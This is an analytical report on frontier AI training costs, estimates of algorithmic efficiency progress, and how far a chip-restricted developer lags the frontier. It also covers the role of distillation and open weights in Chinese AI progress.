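More than two years after publication, Scharre's method for projecting the growth of frontier costs has done well. His doubling time of 9.7 months means that costs multiply by about 2.4 each year. Epoch AI has since estimated the cost of 45 frontier models from hardware depreciation and energy use, and found growth of 2.4 times a year.

The projected path looks accurate through 2025. The $280 million projected for 2024 is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final training runs of all its released models, including GPT-4.5. For 2025, Scharre's rates give a record run of 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is two thirds of the projection and well inside its interval.

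Scharre's projection for 2026 was too high, at least for the runs whose size is publicly known. He projected a record run of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP at a cost of $1.5 billion. In July 2026 Grok 4 still held the record, with about a fifth of that compute, and even the slow end of Scharre's interval is twice what Grok 4 used. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. When his chart ends in July 2026, the record is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Ten times Scharre's starting cost is $500 million, a third of the cost he projected for 2026.

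The record may turn out to be higher, because developers disclose little about their newest models and Poleg warns that the database covers only some of them. Poleg counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Over the 40 months from then to July 2026, Scharre's rate gives growth of 17 times, or about 8 times at the slow end of his interval. Tenfold growth is below his central projection but within his range.

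The newest trend estimates are faster than Scharre's, so they do not explain the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, compared with the 3.3 Scharre assumed, and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. The estimates differ partly because Epoch fits a trend to many models, while Scharre started from one that was far above the trend. Compute for the other models could grow faster than the record simply by catching up with it.

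A better explanation is that developers have used their compute for other work. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes heavy spending on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. It adds that observers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, possibly because Grok 4 lacked some of the other developers' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. Total spending has kept rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, though this includes the cost of serving its customers.

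A cheaper frontier run lowers the restricted developer's bill if the penalty stays the same. But the penalty should be somewhat larger than Scharre projected, because Epoch finds that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. With his 2020 freeze and the faster rate from 2023 onwards, the penalty passes ten in the first half of 2026 and reaches about 13 in 2027. If a frontier run costs $500 million in 2026 and the penalty is about nine, keeping pace would cost about $4.5 billion, compared with $11 billion in the original projection.

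That sum still covers only the final run. If the restricted developer also had to repeat all of its rival's experiments on old chips, the penalty would apply to the entire research bill. OpenAI's bill for 2024 was $5 billion, which a penalty of 3.7 would raise to nearly $19 billion, compared with Scharre's figure of $1 billion for keeping pace that year. But Epoch points out that a competitor who learns from the frontier what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The real cost lies somewhere between the two figures, depending on how much the restricted developer can find out about what works.

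### Earlier forecasts by the same method

The idea that old chips could make training unaffordable predates the controls. Scharre cites *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a 2020 CSET report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, who estimated that without leading-edge chips, training large models could quickly become "economically prohibitive" for a developer. The cost side of his projection follows other work in which analysts extrapolate the growth of training compute, account for better chips, and estimate when training would become unaffordable for everyone.

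*Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, published by Ryan Carey in 2018, projected when the largest training runs would become too expensive for companies and governments. As Scharre summarises it, Carey assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.5 months, as it had recently, and that the price of a unit of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest runs would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million in 2018, it would reach $20 billion, his limit for private companies, in 2021 or 2022, and $200 billion, his limit for governments, a year or two later. Even chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would have delayed this by only three or four years.

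Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise for CSET in *AI and Compute* in January 2022. They assumed that training compute doubles every 3.4 months and compute per dollar every two to four years. At those rates, the cost of a single training run would exceed US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 at the latest.

Both projections far exceeded actual costs. The final run of GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million, while Carey's projection reaches $20 billion around then, 400 times as much. The first of Lohn and Musser's dates has passed, and the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars in an economy of more than $20 trillion. But Carey, Lohn and Musser didn't expect anyone to spend the sums they projected. They extrapolated the trend to show that it could not last. Carey gave it between 3.5 and 10 years. Lohn and Musser gave it two or three, and correctly suspected that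 it was already slowing. When Jaime Sevilla and colleagues re-examined the data in 2022, they found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, and about ten months for the largest models.

Scharre uses the same subtraction with newer measurements, and small differences in the rates account for most of the difference in the results. Compute grows more than elevenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.4 months, and a little more than threefold if it doubles every 7.0 months. After six years, the faster path reaches nearly 2,000 times as much compute as the slower one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast came much closer than either extrapolation. She expected training costs of $300 million to $1 billion by 2025 and assumed that spending growth would slow.

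## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Scharre represents all progress in training methods as a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months, which cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.7 a year. Most later estimates are higher, and they vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the range at 3 to 60 times a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for several different quantities.

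### What the catch-up rate measures

The lag formula needs the catch-up rate. Suppose the first model to reach some capability took F_0 operations to train. Other developers then reach the same level, and after t years the cheapest of their training runs took F_t operations. Then

catch-up rate = log2(F_0 / F_t) / t

The catch-up rate is the number of times the compute needed for a given capability halves in a year. Most researchers quote the factor by which that compute falls in a year, which is 2 raised to the catch-up rate. A threefold annual fall is 1.6 halvings, and a sixtyfold fall is 5.9. The rate includes reductions from any cause, such as better data or the use of another developer's model.

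Efficiency at the frontier is a different quantity, the factor by which a developer using old methods would have to increase its compute to match today's best model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, points out that this is hard to measure because someone would have had to train an enormous model with, say, the methods of 2012. Researchers usually train a series of models with the old methods and extrapolate. Scharre's effective compute depends on efficiency at the frontier, and the lag depends on the catch-up rate, but the basic model uses one number for both.

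The compute needed for a given capability may fall faster for followers than at the frontier, because followers can train on a stronger model's output and already know that the capability is achievable. But if old methods gain very little from extra compute at the frontier, they would need a vast amount of it to match today's models, and the frontier rate would be faster.

Prices are an even less direct measure of training compute. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the price per token can fall while the price of completing a task rises. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but generates thirty times as many tokens while reasoning, the task costs three times as much.

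Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *The Price of Progress* by comparing the cost of running whole benchmarks. The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked only at open models, which controls for competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a price decline of about 3 times a year.

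That figure resembles Scharre's, but it concerns the compute needed to run a model. A developer can reduce that compute by training a smaller network for longer, which may take more training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists the figure beside the 8-month halving time and Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and questions whether their agreement means much. The three figures measure different things, so none of them can be used to confirm another.

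### Where the 8.4 months come from

The 8.4 months go back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The results show how well a model predicts the next word. To these they fitted a scaling law in which loss falls with the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the amount of training data D:

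loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff and D_eff are the actual model size N and amount of training data D, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. If a model from 2020 predicts text better than its size and data would have allowed in 2015, the equation attributes the difference to better methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two factors' growth rates gives the growth rate of compute efficiency.

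Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to the compute falling by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 each year. The ten best versions together give a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

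The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from post-training, when developers improve the model further through methods such as reinforcement learning. A naive extrapolation implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but the gains Ho and colleagues observed in their data were all less than half that large.

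In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho later described a more basic problem. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist of AI, has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

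### Estimates from newer benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text says little about whether a model can write software or solve a mathematical problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It then separates compute from methods in two steps:

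1. Within a family of models trained on the same data with the same methods, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, the average slope is 0.168 units of capability for each unit of the natural logarithm.
2. After subtracting what compute explains, frontier models still improved by 0.297 units a year. To get that improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

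The result depends heavily on the slope. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 per year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a factor of 20, because a flatter slope implies that less of the improvement came from compute and more from methods. Including the statistical uncertainty, the range is a factor of 1 to 50 per year.

The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models at each date. An estimate based on the models that achieved the most with their compute is about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The ninefold figure is closer to the catch-up rate, since a follower wants to know the least compute that will reach a given capability.

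MIRI measured the catch-up rate more directly. For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate for that level. At the median rate across levels, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. The weighted average is a factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

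The higher figure depends heavily on one capability level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that the compute needed for an index score of 45 fell at a rate of 30,000-fold per year. That estimate is based on six models released within seven months. Excluding it and keeping the other weights unchanged lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold per year but hardly changes the median.

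Comparing models from different developers can show a rapid fall in compute even when methods haven't improved. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI.

A commenter on the MIRI post similarly objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were known for using a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so matching them with less compute was easy. Recalculating without these two models gave an average 44-fold fall per year and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the two models did not drive the results. The exclusion of many proprietary models remains a weakness. If OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level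 earlier with less compute, as the post's author thinks plausible, the compute needed for that level fell less steeply than it appears.

The author's overall estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability would fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic similarly forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year.

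Ho's own best guess in 2026 is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This counts all training compute, including post-training. He finds the evidence "pretty shoddy", but is reassured that different approaches all give estimates of several times a year. As a check, he also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took the same amount of training compute and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

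### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test alone affects the measured rate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. A lower target would have made algorithms look less important, because early methods could have reached it with a little more compute. With a high enough target, algorithms would account for almost all of the progress, because early methods might never have reached it at any practical scale.

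Better data account for another part of the spread. Tenfold annual progress would compound to a factor of a million over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but Ho doesn't think the two networks differ enough to explain that. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic text written by other models, and Ho thinks data may account for most of the gains. The 2024 equation does not separate better data from better use of data, so Scharre's "algorithmic efficiency" includes both. Combining the two doesn't distort the lag estimate as long as the restricted developer gets equally good data.

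Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make catching up seem to take especially little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT and took only 3 percent of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A follower that distills another company's model doesn't need to spend compute training the original, but it has to wait until the other company has trained it.

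The MIRI sample includes distilled models, whereas the main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out. Distillation seems an obvious explanation for the gap between their results, but the evidence for this is weak. When the *Rosetta Stone* researchers put distilled models back in, their estimate was about 5 times a year instead of 6. (They also warn that developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the sample without distillation may contain some anyway.)

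Post-training raises the recent estimates and complicates the comparison. Epoch AI cites a one-off gain from the first reasoning models, equivalent to about ten times the training compute on science and mathematics tests. But reasoning models use more compute per answer. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute but needs far more compute per answer, its developer has saved less than the catch-up rate suggests. Some developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes scores improve faster than general ability. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly to account for this.

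### Savings that depend on scale

The statistical estimates are based on the assumption that an innovation reduces compute by the same factor at every scale, so one that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Researchers test this with the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs C_new, the gain is C / C_new, which may change as C grows.

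Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent innovations, which save about the same share of compute at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until a developer has a lot of compute. They class the transformer as compute-dependent and estimate from published translation results that it cut training compute by a factor of 20 to 50. They also class mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as compute-dependent, and put its saving at a factor of about 7.

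The researchers then trained small language models at two sizes. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of them, reports that three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain in a model with 165 million parameters. The compute-dependent innovations made the small models worse but matched the baseline as the models grew. That is the expected direction, but the experiments were too small to show the large gains, and the evidence for those still comes from the published literature.

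In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed or replaced one component of a small transformer at a time. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM network, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Improvements overlap, so one cannot multiply the gains that separate papers report to get the total.

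In training runs over a range of sizes, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By contrast, a modern transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost identically.

Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 comes to 3,360 times:

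- The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352.
- The rebalancing of model size and data contributes 3.7.
- Innovations that do not depend on scale contribute about 2.6.

This is a gain of 2.1 times a year. At 10^16 FLOP, however, the total gain could be as little as 20 times, or 1.3 times a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips. No single yearly rate therefore applies to every developer.

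This matters more to a restricted developer the further behind it is. If the total gain rises steadily between the two scales, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute would have seen progress of 1.9 times a year instead of 2.1, which would add less than a month to its lag. A university laboratory with a millionth of the frontier's compute would have missed most of the gains.

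Growth in compute matters more. The yearly figure of 2.1 assumes that developers use more compute each year, and much of the measured progress comes from using the transformer at ever larger scale. A developer whose compute stays constant gets that benefit once, when it adopts the transformer, and then needs new ideas to improve further. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example in which the efficiency of the same series of models grows by 63 percent a year measured against an LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary transformer.

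These results come from experiments on very small networks. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. The total excludes post-training and improvements in data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would.

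The problem affects direct measurements of catch-up less, because they compare large early models with smaller later ones. If the new methods save less at the smaller scale, the measured rate already reflects that. The problem matters more for the 8.4-month and sixfold estimates, which both assume that savings are the same at every scale.

Scale could also affect who discovers new methods. Josephson argues that developers with little compute will overlook innovations that look useless in small experiments. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few runs are at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top-end chips. A large Chinese developer could still run an experiment of that size, though most universities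 could not.

### What the spread does to the lag

The table applies the main estimates to a developer with a tenth of the frontier's training compute, with frontier compute doubling 1.71 times a year as in Scharre's projection. The last column shows what it would later cost to train a model that originally cost $100 million, if chips did not improve.

| Annual fall in compute | Basis | Lag | Cost after two years |
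|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 12 months | $11 million |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 months | $2.8 million |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 8 months | $1 million |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 7 months | $390,000 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 5 months | $28,000 |

Estimates of the annual factor differ twentyfold, but the resulting lags differ by a factor of only 2.3. The lag depends on how many times the required compute halves each year, and a 60-fold annual reduction involves less than four times as many halvings as a 3-fold one. Frontier compute growth, which is the same in every row, reduces the difference further. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, the range of lags narrows to between 5 and 10 months.

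Ho's 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times a year corresponds to a lag of 5 to 15 months. The upper end of his interval is more plausible for a developer that can distil frontier models than for one that cannot.

The cost of a fixed capability is far more sensitive to the annual factor, because the factor compounds. After two years, the highest and lowest estimates in the table differ 400-fold. The $28,000 figure is especially uncertain because the average behind it depends heavily on a single line that covers less than seven months. Ho and colleagues warn that their results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models, even with every modern improvement, can match much larger ones.

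## Whether a restricted developer gets the same algorithmic gains

A catch-up rate shows how cheaply some developer can reproduce an old capability, but that developer may not be the restricted one. Scharre's cost projection assumes that everyone's methods are equally efficient (A_R = A_F). If the restricted developer's methods are only half as efficient, the cost penalty doubles. For 2027, the penalty would be 20 instead of 10, and the cost would be $74 billion instead of $37 billion.

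Useful methods seldom stay secret for good, so one can treat the shortfall as a delay. Suppose new methods reach the restricted developer d years after the frontier developer starts using them, and algorithmic efficiency doubles c times a year. Then A_F/A_R is 2^(cd), and the lag formula becomes

L = (log2(r) + cd) / (k + c)

The table gives the effect at Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress and at tenfold progress a year, which is Ho's best guess.

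| Delay in methods | Penalty multiplied by, at Scharre's rate | Added lag | Penalty multiplied by, at tenfold a year | Added lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.4 months | 1.8 | 2 months |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.7 months | 3.2 | 4 months |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 5.5 months | 10 | 8 months |

At the faster rate, getting every method a year late adds as large a penalty as going seven years without better chips. But a constant delay multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor, while frozen chips increase it every year. The handicap from late methods grows only if the delay lengthens or progress at the frontier speeds up.

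### How methods reach a follower

Researchers gossip, change employers, and work out from public information what a rival must have done. News alone of a breakthrough can also prompt them to start work on it, as it did with o1. Epoch AI gives another example, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

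A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still be late, because it would have to train a new model. If that takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, the frontier will have advanced another three months by the time the follower finishes. In practice the follower also has to find out which ideas work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they cannot be getting most of their methods ready-made. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the two of them together.

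The exchange of methods is also uneven. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and release their models, so an American company can adopt a Chinese idea as soon as it appears. American companies keep much of their work private, and outsiders cannot reliably measure how far ahead those private methods are.

Researchers also take methods with them when they move, but not many have moved to China. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, reports that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Pay is much lower in China, and a shortage of compute leaves researchers there less free to try new ideas.

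### How much compute a new method takes

If new methods came only from huge experiments, a developer short of chips could not make up for rivals' secrecy by inventing its own. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined this by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models on which these two build. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

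The compute used to develop these innovations varies widely. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The experiments behind Chinchilla took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, though some needed a large cluster for a short test.

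Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. The innovation that used the most compute in his list took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cap at a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute would have ruled out none. He concludes that rival states probably have enough hardware for current algorithmic research and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it.

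His figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale, so researchers used more compute than he counts. But researchers under a cap would have economised and might have managed with less. He also counts every innovation equally, although a few account for most of the gains. Of the two that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found most important, the transformer experiments would have fitted easily under the GPT-2 cap, but the Chinchilla experiments would have exceeded it.

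The compute needed to develop algorithmic innovations is also rising. Among those that took a meaningful number of operations, it grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chip prices fell. If that continues, the median compute in 2028 will be about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware about 1,000 H100s. Both would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier developers used for a training run in 2025, and well within the means of a large Chinese company.

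The catalogue shows that a restricted developer could run almost any single project in it, but this is not enough to support the conclusion about export controls. A research programme consists of many projects, most of which fail. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute might be able to run any one experiment but complete only a tenth as many, so it would discover fewer methods in a year.

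The catalogue also covers a shrinking part of the work. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share will fall from 67 percent to 7 percent. Barnett suspected in 2025 that post-training methods were cheaper to develop, but warned that this might not last as developers spent more on reinforcement learning.

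### Methods first published in China

DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. He warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which inflates the Chinese share. DeepSeek's five innovations all date from 2024, after the controls began, and four are among the eleven that took the most compute in the whole catalogue. DeepSeek evidently had enough chips for fairly large experiments.

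One of the five is multi-head latent attention, or MLA. As a transformer generates text, it stores a record of every earlier token and uses it to compute the next one. For long texts, this record takes up a lot of memory. A model with MLA stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs from that, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users. Barnett estimates that developing MLA took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of GPT-4's training compute.

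Another DeepSeek method, GRPO, saves memory and computation in reinforcement learning by removing a second network that developers commonly train alongside the model. That network predicts how well the model will do, and the training program rewards the model for beating the prediction. With GRPO, the model instead answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average.

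Both methods save something a developer with restricted chips is short of. Epoch AI thinks scarcity may push developers towards risky ideas that save compute, while a company with a far larger training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. But many of the most important innovations, including large transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. *The Imitation Trap*, an August 2026 essay from AI Under Heaven, credits Chinese developers with leading the world in research on model efficiency, but argues they mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones.

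Once DeepSeek publishes a method such as MLA, its rivals can use it too, so the gain cancels out of the cost penalty. A restricted developer would narrow the gap with its rival only if it kept the method to itself, or if the method helped more on worse hardware. For pre-training, Scharre's premise is roughly right: A_R is probably somewhat below A_F, by the equivalent of a delay of months. For reinforcement learning, where frontier developers now spend most, there is too little published evidence to say.

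### Using frontier models for research

Frontier developers can also use their own models for AI research. Epoch AI calls this a "wildcard" because a developer with more chips can run more copies of better models on its research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch described the gains as perhaps noticeable "but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years.

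A frontier developer can also use its models before anyone else. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months before releasing them. Suppose early use of these models doubled the frontier developer's rate of algorithmic progress, and none of the extra progress reached anyone else. The gap in algorithms, A_F/A_R, would then grow 2.7-fold a year, while the gap in chips grows 1.4-fold. The gap in algorithms would reach sevenfold after two years. With the restricted developer's chips frozen, the gap in chips takes six years to get that large.

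That is an extreme case, since some of the extra progress would leak out and followers can use released models for their own research. But it shows how the assumption of equal methods could fail much more badly than it has so far. A follower that stayed the same number of months behind would face a growing penalty, because each month would contain more progress.

### Distillation and open weights

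Distillation saves a restricted developer computation without improving its methods. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and records the answers and any visible reasoning. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Frontier developers have no stronger model to imitate, so they rely on reinforcement learning, which spends much of its computation on failed attempts. The copier skips those attempts and trains only on the finished solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives the example of a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

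Developers routinely distill their own models, and CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI sells its customers tools for it. The dispute is about "adversarial" distillation, in which a developer copies a competitor's model without permission, often through disguised accounts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

Distillation can require little text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's model, Claude. The copier still needs its own compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that the new model's capability depends partly on the compute available to train it and the number of outputs the copier can collect.

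Smaller copies also perform worse. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the copy scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. That smaller copy reached 83.9 percent on MATH, an easier test, so how much worse a small copy looks depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

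Open weights save even more computation. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download them and continue training from there without repeating the pre-training. Most Chinese companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so the others can use whatever one of them learns from an American model.

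Algorithmic gains can also pass from Chinese open models back to American companies. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Inkling, a Western model whose developer was legally free to learn from Moonshot's open Kimi model, but not from GPT or Claude. Open weights give a developer that is far behind a large and immediate gain, but they do little for the leading Chinese companies, which make the best open models themselves.

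Both shortcuts lower the cost of reaching a fixed capability, which raises the catch-up rate. But they don't lower the cost of keeping pace in the strict sense of matching a frontier model on the day it appears, because the developer has nothing to copy yet.

### What American companies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "distillation attacks". According to a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic said the companies had used many fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 13 million of these came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, where a model edits files, runs programs and corrects its own errors. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges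 to Alibaba.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that an American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers also deny that their progress comes from distillation. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

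The number of messages a developer sends to Claude doesn't show how much its own model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what the three companies in the February case used Claude for, and calls the impact "very mixed". Much distillation uses a model to clean and refine existing data, which many models can do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that output from a frontier model is an excellent way to start training a model to reason, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan likewise argued in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers' published research contains genuine innovations.

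### How much of the lead distillation recovers

The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. ChinaTalk describes its method, which has two steps:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
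2. Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 indicates how much compute a copier saves. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months.

80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The lag formula uses the logarithm of the ratio, so halving the lag means reducing the ratio from 16 to its square root, 4.

The lag formula gives a similar starting point. At Scharre's growth rates, a 16-fold ratio means a lag of 15 months, and a fourfold saving is equivalent to about 8 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, the lag is about 10 months and the saving is equivalent to 5. However, the formula uses the ratio of compute in two developers' training runs, while IFP's 16 is the ratio of all the compute the companies can use. These ratios can differ a lot because companies divide their chips differently between training,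 experiments and serving customers.

The factor of four is the weakest part of the estimate. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, which a company copying Claude or GPT cannot count on. The saving also varied greatly with the test. Epoch AI found from the same experiments that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH.

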